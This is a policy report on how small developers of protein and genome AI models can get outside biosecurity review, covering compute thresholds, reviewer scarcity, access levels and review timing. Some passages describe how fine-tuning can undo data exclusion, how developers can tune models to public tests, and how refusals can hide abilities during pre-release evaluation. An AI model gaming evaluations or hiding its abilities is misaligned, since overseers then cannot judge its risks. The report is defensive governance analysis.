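Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is an attractive trigger for outside review because a developer can calculate it in advance and an outsider can check it from a few published numbers. The US executive order of October 2023 required companies to report to the government on models that were trained mainly on biological sequences and used more than 10²³ operations. The reports had to cover red teaming and security, but the order did not call for outside review. The next administration revoked the order in January 2025.

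| Model | Operations in training | Compared with 10²³ | How the developer released it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evo 1 | 1.26 × 10²² | One-eighth | Open weights |
| Evo 2, 7 billion parameters | About 9.4 × 10²² | Just below | Open weights |
| ESMC 6B | 2.37 × 10²³ | 2.4 times | Open weights |
| ESM3, 98 billion parameters | 1.07 × 10²⁴ | 11 times | Hosted |
| Evo 2, 40 billion parameters | 2.25 × 10²⁴ | 22 times | Open weights |

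Brixi and colleagues estimated the figures for Evo 1, ESM3 and the larger Evo 2. EvolutionaryScale gives a rounded figure of 10²⁴ for ESM3. The ESMC figure is from EvolutionaryScale's *ESM Cambrian*. The figure for the smaller Evo 2 is six operations per parameter per DNA letter, multiplied by its published size (6.5 billion parameters) and training data (2.4 trillion letters). The same calculation reproduces the published figures for Evo 1 and the larger Evo 2.

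Evo 1, the model that prompted the critique by Bloomfield's group, would have needed eight times as much compute to meet the trigger. The trigger would have covered the largest ESM3 model, which is hosted, but not the downloadable ESM3-open. It would also have covered only one of the two Evo 2 models, which Arc released together. The smallest ESMC model took 1.26 × 10²² operations, the same as Evo 1, but its developers built it to represent proteins, not to generate DNA.

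These misses show that the threshold fails to pick out the models that worried specialists. A published critique doesn't prove that a model is dangerous, though, so we can't conclude that the threshold would have let a dangerous model through.

A fixed threshold also becomes outdated quickly. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* found that the compute used for such models had grown eight- to tenfold a year. At that rate, the successor to a typical leading model with Evo 1's compute would exceed the threshold in about a year. The word "mainly" also left a gap, because a large text model could learn from nearly every known protein sequence while biology remained a small part of its training data. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) notes that small models sometimes match or beat larger ones, and that a developer can manipulate the share of biological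 data to avoid the definition.

A capability-based trigger can catch a small, specialised model, such as the gene-therapy example at NTI's level 3, regardless of the size of its training run. But it too might have missed Evo 1. Evo 1's developers trained it on microbial genomes and left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, so on a strict reading it had none of the listed capabilities. On a broader reading, it deserves a second look because it can write new DNA for many kinds of microbe.

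The capability approach also requires judgement that a small group may lack. The Johns Hopkins version relies on what developers claim, and a developer who hasn't noticed a dangerous use won't claim it. Confirming that a design works may take laboratory experiments that carry their own accident risk, which is why the US government has asked for evaluations that use harmless stand-ins. Counting operations takes no biosecurity training, so a group might keep compute as a backup check and look again at any model above 10²³ operations, without automatically clearing models below that figure.

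### The case for proportionate review

Many protein designers think that warnings of danger go beyond the evidence, and the 2024 community commitments warned against exaggerating it. Sceptics can point out that Google DeepMind knew of no attempted misuse of a protein-design model in 2024, and that even Pannu and colleagues, who want more testing, counted only one fully validated capability on their list.

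Restricting access to a model also has drawbacks. Many journals and funders require authors to share data and tools, and several of the people Carter and Butchello interviewed had negotiated with publishers over what they could withhold. Checks on whether a user is legitimate tend to favour established, well-funded institutions over newer ones, particularly those in the Global South. If a group delays releasing a harmless model for months while it looks for a reviewer, other scientists can't use the model during that time.

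This argument is right about most models, and right that direct evidence of harm is thin. It is less convincing for an open-weight release of a model with a capability from the high-consequence lists, because the lack of reported misuse mostly concerns earlier, weaker models, and the developer can't take the weights back if evidence of misuse appears later.

The biosecurity specialists accept much of the argument. Pannu and colleagues want reviewers to use "a scalpel rather than an ax". They say it would be very informative to learn that most models cannot do anything on their list. The Johns Hopkins center told the US government that not every biological model needs safety measures.

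General models at NTI's level 2 remain in dispute. Carter and Butchello would restrict downloads because the models are so general, even though nobody has validated their designs in a laboratory. A protein designer could fairly ask to see a dangerous result first. A short written review is a proportionate compromise for these models because it costs less than building an access system and doesn't commit the group to withholding anything.

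### What to put in the review brief

With a written brief, the reviewer knows what to judge, and later readers can compare the reviewer's answer with the question. The group can draft much of the brief before training, when it can still change the data or budget for a hosted version.

The brief should start by describing the model's tasks, the organisms it covers, how well it performs and which results the group has confirmed in the laboratory. Much of this can come from ordinary performance tests. The Johns Hopkins center recommends that developers of models that generate sequences or structures test them on viral proteins using ProteinGym, the public collection of laboratory measurements that EvolutionaryScale used for ESM3. The group should also list the relevant abilities it did not test, so that the reviewer doesn't assume the model lacks them.

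The next question is what the model adds to the tools people already have. For each task, the group can name the best public tool and compare its score with the model's. Also including a tool from several years ago helps to reveal a gradual rise in risk. The reviewer then has to judge who would gain. Halstead argues in *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* that some of these tools could advance the scientific frontier instead of lowering the skill needed for misuse, in which case the people to worry about are already experts. Judging who would gain requires knowing how weapons programmes work and where they get stuck, so the group should put this to the reviewer as an open question.

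The reviewer needs to know the data sources, which sequences the group left out, how it identified them and what related material stayed in. Few small groups can afford to train an unfiltered model to measure the effect of an exclusion, as EvolutionaryScale did. A group that hasn't measured the effect should say so, because the reviewer may otherwise treat the exclusion as a proven safeguard.

The reviewer should also consider how users could change the model after release, such as by training an open model further on their own data or connecting it to other software. Zakaria warns that the risk changes fundamentally when someone links a biological tool to a general-purpose AI that can plan, or builds it into a system that runs repeated rounds of design by itself. The brief should say whether the group has tested the model under any of these conditions.

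The group should describe the proposed form of release in more detail than "open" or "closed". Carter and Butchello distinguish between publishing the code, the training data and the weights. The code alone may be enough for a journal to assess a new method. Anyone with the code, the data and enough computing power can rebuild the model, so withholding only the weights gives much less protection to models that are cheap to train, as most small groups' models are. A hosted version allows looser checks on users, but somebody has to pay for the servers and keep them running after the student who built them has left. The group should describe at least two options it could afford and ask the reviewer to compare them.

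Finally, before the reviewer starts, the group should write down which findings would change its plan. Pannu and colleagues want developers to disclose the required actions before training and testing. A small group could simply commit that, if the model clearly outperforms every public tool on a capability from the high-consequence lists, the group will publish the code and offer hosted access but withhold the weights and any training data that would let others rebuild the model. If no finding would change the plan, the group should tell the reviewer, who may prefer to spend the time on another model.

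## Finding reviewers in a small pool of experts

Few people can answer every question in a group's brief, because the questions draw on the expertise of several professions. NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026), the overview of a group that compares ways of testing AI models' biological abilities, describes how to judge risk from a test score. An assessor has to specify who might cause harm, in what setting and by what route, and then show that the model would weaken an obstacle on that route or make the harm worse.

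Suppose a protein model scores well at predicting how mutations affect a viral protein. A specialist in machine learning on sequences can judge whether the score is sound. A virologist (or, for a toxin, a toxicologist) can judge whether the predictions would save anyone laboratory work. Companies that make DNA to order screen their orders, and someone who works on that screening knows how well it handles new designs. A security specialist can judge whether anyone with the means to misuse the model would want to. In *The time window before biological AI spreads*, Trump, Groff-Vindman and Cummings (2026) add clinical medicine, agriculture and laboratory operations to the list, and point out that these experts are spread across universities, hospitals, public-health laboratories and DNA synthesis companies.

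Each of these skills takes years to learn, and hardly any career requires all of them. Specialist organisations hire teams to cover them. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security employs scientists, doctors, lawyers, economists and national security experts. SecureBio's AI team covers virology, machine learning, software engineering and policy, according to *2025 in Review* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026).

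A small developer should look for two or three people instead of one. It already understands its own model, so it mostly needs a virologist or toxicologist and someone who knows screening or security. An outside machine learning specialist matters more when the developer reports that its model cannot do something. A low score rules out an ability only if the test could detect it and the testers got the model to perform as well as it can, which the developer has little incentive to try hard to do.

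### Where a small developer can ask

Small developers have no obvious way to request an outside review of a protein or genome model. SecureBio's assessment principles, NTI's working-group overview, RAND's latest testing report and Rosetta Commons' fellowship notices contain no offer of such a review and no price list, so a developer has to write to experts and ask.

SecureBio comes closest to what the group needs, because it already assesses models before release. It asks some for-profit firms to cover the cost of an assessment and accepts no money for other assessments, but it doesn't say what it would charge a university. Its published examples are OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which are general-purpose models. Its work with protein models has included testing whether chatbots can operate them. Mueller and Donoughe planned to study the most advanced biological AI models more closely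 in 2026, and they invite anyone who wants to "pressure-test" an evaluation or safeguard to get in touch. SecureBio is probably more likely to agree to assess an unusual model than a routine one.

University centres do this work as research, so the terms depend on the individual academic. The Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* (2025) credits Tina Hernandez-Boussard, a professor of medicine at Stanford, and members of her lab with helping to develop and release Evo 2 responsibly. She was also a co-author. Co-authorship costs a developer no money, so it appeals to a group without a budget.

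Published critics are the easiest specialists to find and have already shown they care about the subject. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) gives contact addresses for two of the field's most active critics, Doni Bloomfield and Jassi Pannu. A group with some money could also try independent consultants. Sarah Carter, who co-wrote NTI's managed access framework, signed a 2025-era statement under the name Science Policy Consulting. Jaime Yassif and Nikki Teran, who co-wrote an NTI article on protein design safeguards, work through their own firms.

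Despite its prominence, NTI offers limited help with a particular model, because its working group will not evaluate or certify individual models or make release decisions for its members. Membership is by invitation and limited to people whose organisations develop or run biological evaluations. NTI arranges a short call with anyone interested. Members may discuss only information that is already public, so a developer could not show them an unreleased model. The working group plans to produce a shared template for reporting evaluations, which a small team could use without joining.

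RAND chooses its own subjects, but its AI centre publishes an address for enquiries. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested whether chatbot-based agents could find and operate biological tools, using ESM3 and a program called EVEscape as case studies. RAND started the project and paid for it from its own income and donations. Both tools were already public, so the study was not a service to their developers.

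The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS) works mainly on DNA synthesis screening. A developer could sensibly consult it about that part of the brief, but would have to ask whether IBBIS reviews models at all, and on what terms.

The biosecurity fellow at Rosetta Commons could be a good source of introductions for protein designers. Rosetta Commons (2024) gave the first fellow, Samuel Curtis, the job of doing research and bringing protein designers together with policy specialists. He went on to run a roundtable, a workshop and a survey, and he is the lead author of the consortium's comment to the US government. The fellowship lasts twelve months, and Rosetta Commons (2025) advertised it as a remote post whose holder sets their own agenda. Reviewing models is not the fellow's job, and one person could not do it for a consortium that includes hundreds of developers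 and scientists in more than 100 laboratories.

Government AI institutes mostly buy the same expertise that a small developer is looking for. SecureBio won a contract to develop biological threat evaluations for the European Commission's AI Office, as part of a consortium led by the research group FAR.AI. It had earlier received an award from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (SecureBio, 2026). Under a White House order of June 2026, developers may volunteer a model for government testing up to 30 days before release, but the order covers advanced models in cybersecurity, so the maker of a small protein model cannot apply (Trump et al., 2026).

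### How small the pool is

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of how many people can review a biological AI model. Mueller and Donoughe report that SecureBio's AI team tripled in 2025 but don't give its size. NTI keeps its working group's membership list private. Google DeepMind consulted more than 50 experts about AlphaFold, though over several years and in many fields.

NTI's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks*, a warning about AI and the life sciences, gives another partial count. Its 43 signatories include a former prime minister of New Zealand and several computer scientists, so well under 43 could review a protein model. Many qualified people did not sign, so the full pool of reviewers could still be larger than 43.

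The same people repeatedly appear in different roles, which is better evidence that the pool is small. The table lists some of those who appear most often.

| Person | Model papers | Biosecurity papers and statements | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jassi (Jaspreet) Pannu | Evo 2, ESMC | 2024 critique of Evo 1; 2025 list of dangerous capabilities; test of Evo 2's data exclusion; 2026 paper on pathogen data | Johns Hopkins; "Director" at Biohub |
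| Tina Hernandez-Boussard | Evo 1, Evo 2 | 2024 critique; test of Evo 2's data exclusion; 2026 paper on pathogen data | Stanford |
| Madelena Ng | Evo 1, Evo 2 | 2024 critique | Stanford, on the Evo 2 paper |
| Doni Bloomfield | None found | 2024 critique; 2025 list; 2026 paper on pathogen data | Fordham law school |
| Moritz Hanke | None found | 2025 list; test of Evo 2's data exclusion; 2026 paper on pathogen data | Johns Hopkins |
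| James Diggans | None found | NTI statement; US government study of protein design risks | Twist Bioscience, a DNA synthesis company |

The Evo 2 paper credits a Jaspreet Pannu at Stanford, and Biohub's *ESMC* model card credits a Jassi Pannu. They are almost certainly the same person. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's profile *Jassi Pannu, MD* records that she spent a decade at Stanford before moving in 2025, which fits the Evo 2 affiliation. Wikipedia's *Draft:Jassi Pannu*, an unreviewed draft that anyone can edit, gives Jaspreet as her other name. Biohub's profile *Jassi Pannu* describes the same Johns Hopkins scholar and gives her title as "Director", without specifying what the title covers or when she took it up. If it is a staff post, her work on ESMC was in-house expertise, not outside review.

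Her record shows how much a small field relies on a few people. She has criticised one genome model, helped with its successor, led the work on which capabilities developers should test for, and co-authored a new family of protein models. She has also advised Google, the National Academies of Sciences and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for large AI developers. All of this is public and none of it is improper, but a developer who wants a reviewer with no links to other developers may have to look beyond the best-known experts.

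Reviewers from different institutions may not have independent views. The 2026 paper on pathogen data has nine authors, who come from Fordham, Johns Hopkins, Oxford, Stanford, and RAND and its European arm. All but the two from RAND also worked on Evo 2, the critique of Evo 1, the list of dangerous capabilities or the test of Evo 2's data exclusion. A group that wrote to one person at each institution could end up with a panel of co-authors.

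Tracing names this way finds only people who publish. A virologist in a government laboratory or a screening specialist at a synthesis company may be an excellent reviewer but never sign a policy paper. The pool is therefore larger than it appears, but a university group with no contacts can write only to the people it can find.

Large AI companies also compete for these experts. Mueller and Donoughe report that all the leading laboratories have cited SecureBio's tests, naming Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. In 2025 SecureBio also assessed models before release, licensed its tests to several laboratories, and supplied lists of dangerous topics for filtering training data. Some specialists work directly for the companies, such as Anjali Gopal of Anthropic, who signed NTI's statement. A university group that offers only an acknowledgement in a preprint has little to attract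 reviewers.

### A worked example of capacity

An example with invented but plausible numbers shows how large the shortage of reviewers could be. If 60 models a year needed outside review, and each needed three reviewers for five days, the reviews would take 900 expert-days. If 30 experts were willing to give ten days each, they would supply 300 expert-days, enough for a full review of only 20 models.

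The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Expert-days needed | Expert-days available | Models fully reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 900 | 300 | 20 of 60 |
| 8 models a year need review | 120 | 300 | All 8 |
| 180 models a year need review | 2,700 | 300 | 20 of 180 |
| One day per reviewer | 180 | 300 | All 60 |
| Twenty days per reviewer | 3,600 | 300 | 5 of 60 |
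| Two reviewers per model | 600 | 300 | 30 of 60 |
| 60 experts | 900 | 600 | 40 of 60 |
| 30 days from each expert | 900 | 900 | All 60 |

The calculation only multiplies, so halving any of the three demand figures has the same effect. The most important assumption is therefore the one we know least about, the number of models that need review. Epoch AI found 1,196 models released since September 2024. If that represents about eighteen months of releases, developers publish roughly 800 a year. The share of tools that would earn RAND's Red rating is between 1% and 23%, which gives between 8 and about 180 models a year. There would be enough reviewers for 8 models, but if 180 needed review, nine in ten would not get it.

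The time each reviewer needs is nearly as uncertain. Commenting on a well-written brief might take one day, but Trump and colleagues expect that assessing the biological risks of a model's behaviour may take weeks or months, and twenty working days is the bottom of that range.

The example also treats experts as interchangeable, which overstates how many models they can review. Suppose each review needs one specialist in DNA synthesis screening and only five of the 30 experts qualify. Those five have 50 days between them, which limits reviews to ten models even if virologists have time to spare.

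### What happens when reviewers are scarce

A shortage on this scale would normally produce a queue, but researchers can skip a review that is voluntary. *AI and biosecurity*, a critique that Bloomfield's group published in *Science* in 2024, lists academic pressure to publish quickly among the reasons voluntary risk assessment will not be sufficient. A doctoral student who needs a paper this year is more likely to skip a review than to wait six months for one. The shortage would then be hard to see, because it would lead to missing reviews instead of a waiting list.

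A small pool of experts also narrows the range of opinion. If the same few people list the dangerous capabilities, design the tests and review the models, a danger they have all overlooked could go unnoticed at every stage. A developer could just as easily hear the same exaggerated worry from three reviewers and mistake it for independent confirmation. A reviewer from outside the policy world, such as a working virologist, would help with both problems.

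Shared funding is harder to spot. The philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving supports both SecureBio's AI work and the RAND centre that tested ESM3. RAND says its donors do not influence its findings, and there is no evidence that this funder has affected either organisation's conclusions. Still, a developer that consulted both would have two reviewers funded partly by the same source.

### Paying reviewers without buying the answer

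Paying a reviewer creates a conflict of interest, but so do most of the alternatives. An unpaid reviewer may hope for co-authorship, early access to the model or a future job. A reviewer who builds a competing model may gain from a delayed release. The practical aim is to keep any reward independent of the reviewer's conclusions and to disclose it to readers.

EBRC (2024) distinguishes red teaming that outsiders do independently from red teaming that a developer sponsors. Some sponsors have little or no say in how the testers work, while others direct them towards particular concerns. A developer that directs the testers gets answers to the questions it already had but may never learn which ones it missed. Large companies often define the scope of outside testing themselves, according to SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*.

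SecureBio's rules are the most useful model for a small group to copy. SecureBio never accepts funding that depends on its results, and it chooses its own methods. Its public reports disclose whether the developer paid, and it declares other conflicts of interest. These rules remove the most direct incentive to favor the client, but an evaluator that hopes for another contract still has a reason to keep the client happy. That risk is lower in a one-off review for a university than in repeated work for a large laboratory.

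A small group could agree on a fixed fee before the work starts and pay it when the report arrives, whatever the conclusion. It could ask each reviewer to declare any employment, fees, shared papers, shared funders and competing projects from the past few years, and publish the declarations with the announcement. Trump and colleagues want developers to publish conflict-of-interest rules for any outside review of a model before release. If a specialist is already a co-author on the project, the group can keep their help with the design and ask someone else to do the review.

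The cost is a guess because there are no published prices. At an assumed $1,000 a day, the 15 days in the worked example would cost $15,000 per model, and all 60 reviews would cost $900,000 a year. A university laboratory would find $15,000 a serious expense if it had not included it in its grant application, but the yearly total would be modest for a large philanthropic funder or a government science agency.

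### Making the experts go further

Reusable tests are the quickest way to save expert time. If a standard set of tests cut each reviewer's work from five days to two, the 60 models would need 360 expert-days, not far above the 300 available. Reviewers could focus on interpreting the results instead of inventing a new test for every model. NTI's planned reporting template would also save time, because reviewers would know where to find the testing conditions and known limitations.

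Reviewers need to watch for the limits of tests. NTI's working group warns that none of the evaluations it studies measures biological risk directly, and that changing the settings or procedure can alter the same model's score. Developers can also train towards a public test, deliberately or not. SecureBio keeps some of its tasks private and compares the results, but someone has to maintain and run the private set.

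Software can take over part of the ongoing work for hosted models. Yassif, Teran and Palmer, in *AI Can Design New Proteins. It’s Time to Build Real Biosecurity Guardrails*, describe an NTI prototype that checks which protein a user wants a new design to bind to, and flags targets important to human health. Several developers could share it, so they would not each need an expert to write their own rules. It is an early version for one kind of design tool, and the list of harmful targets needs more work. It also offers little protection for an open-weight release.

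A shared panel could save expert time by first deciding which models need a full review. Suppose one panel member spent half a day reading each of the 60 briefs, and a third of the models went on to full review. The reading would take 30 days and the reviews 300, for a total of 330 days instead of the 900 needed to review every model in full. A standing panel could also recruit the rarer specialists once for everyone and apply one set of conflict rules. It would give a few people a lot of influence, so it should rotate its members and publish their names. NTI's working group has ruled out this role for itself, and none of the other organisations above offers it.

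Retainers, which pay experts to keep time free, would work well alongside a panel. In the example, 30 experts giving 30 days each would close the gap without recruiting anyone new. Whether they would agree depends on their employers as much as on the fee, because a professor or a synthesis company's head of security cannot easily give up six working weeks. Carter and Butchello ask funders to pay for technical projects and practical workshops on managed access, and the same funders could reasonably pay for reviewers' time.

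Hiring in-house staff, as Biohub has done, makes sense for an organisation that releases models regularly, but it can shrink the pool for everyone else. If five of the 30 experts took such jobs and stopped reviewing for others, the supply of review time would fall from 300 days to 250. A small laboratory couldn't afford a full-time specialist, though a university might employ one for all its biology and computing departments.

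Training is the slowest remedy. A fellowship that produced one new reviewer a year would add ten days to the annual supply, and the shortfall in the example is 600 days. Some of its fellows would also go to large AI companies. Teaching protein designers enough biosecurity to write a good brief may help sooner, since the reviewer would no longer have to spend the first day working out what the model does.

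## What reviewers see and how much time they get

A laboratory has to decide what to show its reviewers, and when. Large AI companies face the same choice, and *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sets out the options. With black-box access, an evaluator can only put questions to a model and read its answers. With white-box access, the evaluator can also inspect and alter the model's internal workings. Grey-box access lies in between. The paper treats documents and time separately from access to the model, because even a complete set of documents can't reveal everything that hands-on work would.

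They assume the developer is a company with trade secrets to protect. A university group that plans to publish its model's weights has fewer secrets and less money, so its review may start with a conversation.

### From a conversation to the weights

An expert can often tell from an hour-long call whether the group is worrying about an unrealistic misuse and whether the model deserves a closer look. The expert can't verify what the group tells them, so the group shouldn't later describe the call as an assessment.

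A reviewer who has the draft paper can check its argument. The Frontier Model Forum lists mistakes that reviewers commonly find in safety documents, such as treating a lack of evidence for a danger as evidence that there is none. A paper makes this mistake if it calls a genome model safe when nobody has tried to get harmful output from it. But a paper describes what the team meant to do, so a reviewer who has only the paper would not find out if a software bug had let excluded sequences into the training data.

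The list of training data shows what the model could have learned. The least useful version only names the excluded organisms. Charnock and colleagues describe fuller versions, which give the share of the data that could serve both harmful and peaceful purposes, an estimate of how much of it slipped past the filters, and the rules for selecting and removing data. A virologist could use these to spot a mislabelled group of sequences that the filter missed, but couldn't tell how much the model learned from whatever remained. In 2024 the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security asked the US government to develop tools that detect highly sensitive biological data in training sets, which would make this check faster and less dependent on labels.

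The developer's test results are direct evidence about the model. A reviewer can see which abilities the developer tested and how the scores compare with those of public tools. Low scores need the most care. As SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* explains, a score is usually a lower bound, because a motivated user with time to spare can get more out of a model than a standard test does. Wrongly clearing a dangerous model is also far worse than wrongly suspecting a safe one.

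Companies sometimes give evaluators an assurance instead of results. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI told the evaluation non-profit METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's. A small group can do better by sending reviewers the code, raw outputs and failed runs, so they can repeat any result close to a threshold.

Through an interface, a reviewer can put their own questions to the model, check surprising scores and try things that the group didn't think of. The interface to a genome model should return probability scores as well as sequences, because Charnock and colleagues note that such scores give steadier estimates from fewer trials. But a reviewer can try only a tiny part of what users might ask, so finding nothing harmful in a few days is weak evidence that the model can't do harm. A basic interface also doesn't let the reviewer alter the model, which anyone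 who downloads an open-weight release can do.

A reviewer needs the weights, or equivalent access on the group's own machines, to test what the model does after further training. With that access, the reviewer can also connect the model to an AI agent. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) recommends testing the model and agent together as one system.

Fear of theft makes companies hesitate to hand over weights, but it is a weak reason to withhold them from reviewers if a group plans to publish them a month later. A group that doesn't trust three named experts with its model will struggle to justify an open-weight release. The group does have to prevent a leak before it decides whether to release the model, because a leak would make the review pointless. A copy that a reviewer has altered to test the model's limits could also be more dangerous than the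 original, so the reviewer should delete it or keep it on the group's machines.

The costs in the next table are rough estimates for a small group with good records, not published figures.

| What the reviewer gets | Cost to a small team | Confidentiality it calls for |
|---|---|---|
| A conversation | An hour or two | An understanding about what the expert may repeat |
| The draft paper | Almost nothing, since the paper exists | The discretion expected of a journal referee |
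| The training-data list | One to three days of staff time | A written agreement if any data are unpublished or belong to a partner |
| The developer's test results | Two to five days to write up, after weeks of testing | Named readers and encrypted files, because some results may be information hazards |
| Use through an interface | About a week to set up, plus computing | Personal accounts that expire, and limits on who reads the logs |
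| The weights | Hours to copy, and several days to help the reviewer run them | A signed agreement, a secure machine and deletion afterwards |

The logs need protection for the reviewer's sake too. A record of what a biosecurity expert asked a genome model may be more sensitive than anything in the model's documentation, and some evaluators reuse private test questions that the logs would reveal. The two sides also need a separate agreement on what each may publish afterwards.

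Hosting is the hardest of these costs for a university group to cover with an ordinary grant. Carter and Butchello want funders to offer free or cheap computing to developers who host models under managed access, and reviewers could have accounts on the same servers.

The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to share only the information that an assessment needs. For a narrow model that will stay on the developer's server, reviewers may need only the test results and an interface. They need more access for an open-weight release, because users will have the weights themselves.

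### Testing what users could turn the model into

*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, the 2025 paper that introduced the BioRiskEval framework, reports that people who altered Evo 2 could in some cases quickly recover what data exclusion had removed. Reviewers who test a model only as released may therefore underestimate what it can do after users modify it.

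The amount recovered matters too. In *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Siegel and Henderson caution that Evo 2's predictive abilities remain too modest and unreliable for anyone to easily turn them into a weapon. The finding means that Arc's published tests, all on the unaltered model, could not have settled whether Arc was right to release Evo 2, but it doesn't establish that the release was wrong.

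OpenAI faced the same problem with gpt-oss, the open-weight chatbot it tested before and after altering. According to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, the company gave extra weight to how much gpt-oss would add to what existing models could already do, because it could not meaningfully intervene after release. Across SecureBio's four tests, gpt-oss did about as well as OpenAI's own hosted model o3 and better than an open model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. OpenAI did not alter the rival models similarly, so the comparison probably overstates what gpt-oss added, which is safer than understating it.

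A small laboratory can't match that effort, but it can ask a machine learning specialist to spend a few days trying to improve the model at the tasks that worry the other reviewers. The specialist should record how much time and computing power the attempt took. A determined user could use more of both, so readers should treat the result as a minimum estimate of how far the model can be improved.

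### Before training or after it

A reviewer who sees the list of training data before training can still influence what the model is trained on. If they notice that the filter has missed something, the group edits a file and runs the filter again, which takes a day or two. A reviewer who first sees the finished paper can raise the same objection, but the group then has to retrain the model or release it as it is.

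Suppose a laboratory's genome model takes as much computing to train as Evo 1 did, 1.26 × 10²² operations. If each rented chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, training takes 8,750 chip-hours, or about 15 days on 24 chips. At $3 per chip-hour, the run costs roughly $26,000. Retraining would cost the same again, and the laboratory would have to repeat every experiment in the paper with the new model. A reviewer consulted after training knows this and may settle for a sentence in the discussion section instead of asking for retraining.

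Early reviewers can also suggest experiments that are cheap only at that stage. For about $525 at the assumed prices, the group could train two small trial models, one with the doubtful sequences and one without, each using a hundredth of the full computing budget. The results might not carry over to the full model, and the group would have to keep the unfiltered one private, but reviewers would have some evidence about whether excluding the sequences has any effect.

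The Frontier Model Forum also finds reviews of test methods most valuable while developers can still change the design. A reviewer can then point out that a proposed test measures general knowledge of biology instead of a dangerous ability. Agreeing on the tests in advance also stops developers from choosing, perhaps unintentionally, the comparisons that make their model look good.

An early review can't replace a later one, because nobody knows what a model can do until it exists. The later review should use the version the group intends to publish. Charnock and colleagues warn that a company may change a model so much during a long evaluation that the version the evaluators tested no longer resembles the one it releases. A small group can avoid this by freezing the model before the reviewers start.

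### How long outside reviewers have had

The developers' main safety statements for the four biological releases compared earlier give no figure for how long any outsider spent on a model. Google DeepMind consulted many experts, for example, but readers can't tell whether any one of them spent an hour or a month on its model.

More is public about reviews of chatbots. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues found that companies often allow much less, and that outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. They write that evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones or repeat those that failed, and so tend to find only the obvious problems.

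SecureBio had six weekdays in April 2026 to assess two pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with the model's biological filter switched off. It ran four sets of questions on biological knowledge, including 322 on practical virology, and used another 542 prompts to check whether the model refused dangerous requests and answered harmless ones. It also ran two sets of tasks that required the model to plan and use software, one of which followed a protein-design project through nine steps. Three staff scientists also questioned the model by hand for about 22 hours in total.

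SecureBio named several limits of its testing. The model refused so many of the protein-design tasks that the remaining answers supported few conclusions. The team didn't systematically test whether a determined user could get around the refusals. Comparing the model with the previous one, GPT-5.4, was difficult because the two had different safeguards.

The 22 hours come to less than three working days for one person. SecureBio could test so much in a week because it had written and checked its tests long before OpenAI sent the model. Reviewers of a genome model have far fewer existing tests to use, so they would learn less in the same time. They avoid one of SecureBio's difficulties because a genome model doesn't refuse requests, but excluding data from training can hide an ability in a similar way.

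OpenAI gave SecureBio deeper access for its next assessment. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes several versions of the model, including one without trained refusals, which let SecureBio measure abilities that the ordinary model's refusals would have hidden. The public summary gives no dates for the access. SecureBio tested the model's safeguards only after OpenAI had released it to a limited group of trusted organisations. The model refused 66% of high-risk prompts, whereas the best models refuse more than 90%. OpenAI could still strengthen the safeguards because it hosts the model.

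SecureBio has a policy of publishing how long it had access to a model, and it says in its reports if that access was too limited for a sound judgement. A small group could ask its own reviewers to do both at no extra cost.

### Why studies of human users rarely fit

To measure how much a model helps a person, researchers have to compare people who have the model with people who don't, because tests on the model alone don't show this. Such studies usually take months. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted five laboratory tasks, some with chatbots and some with only the internet. They had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Computer-based studies can be slow too. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), ten people without a scientific background worked through written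 questions over two months.

Preparation takes even longer. One of the laboratory trial's organisers reports that four people worked on it for more than a year and that it cost $1.9 million (METR, 2026). Companies usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, and four new frontier models came out while the trial was running.

In an essay, SecureBio estimates that a good human study costs millions of dollars, while a set of test questions costs tens or hundreds of thousands. The organiser thinks the gap is smaller, noting that one well-known question set cost $2.9 million. The organiser also thinks people who can run a trial well are scarcer than money.

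The results also depend heavily on the task. In the laboratory trial, chatbots did not significantly improve novices' overall success, though they showed signs of helping with individual steps. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that on computer-based tasks, novices with chatbots were 4.16 times more accurate than those with only the internet. Neither study shows how much a genome model would help a trained biologist, who is more likely to use one. A study of that question would have to recruit experts and define success in original research, and METR's account describes both as substantially harder.

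The organiser proposes running large human studies perhaps twice a year and relying on quicker tests in between. If a study finds a problem, the company tightens its safeguards. According to the account, this fails when a developer can't reverse a release, as with open weights. Researchers could instead study skilled users of a genome model that is already public, such as Evo 2, without delaying any release. Reviewers could then compare later models' test scores with those of a model whose practical value they knew.

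### A timetable for a ten-person laboratory

A hypothetical laboratory of ten people plans to publish the weights of a genome model, which it will train on the 24 chips costed earlier. It has recruited a virologist, a DNA-screening specialist and a machine learning specialist for five days each. The review starts before training and lasts eight weeks. The last column shows what remains of the review if the laboratory instead starts it after training the model and drafting the paper, and allows two weeks.

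| Week | Work in the eight-week review | Expert-days | Laboratory staff-days | What remains in two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reviewers read the brief and the training-data list | 1.5 | 3 | Reviewers read the brief, data list, paper and test results together (3 expert-days) |
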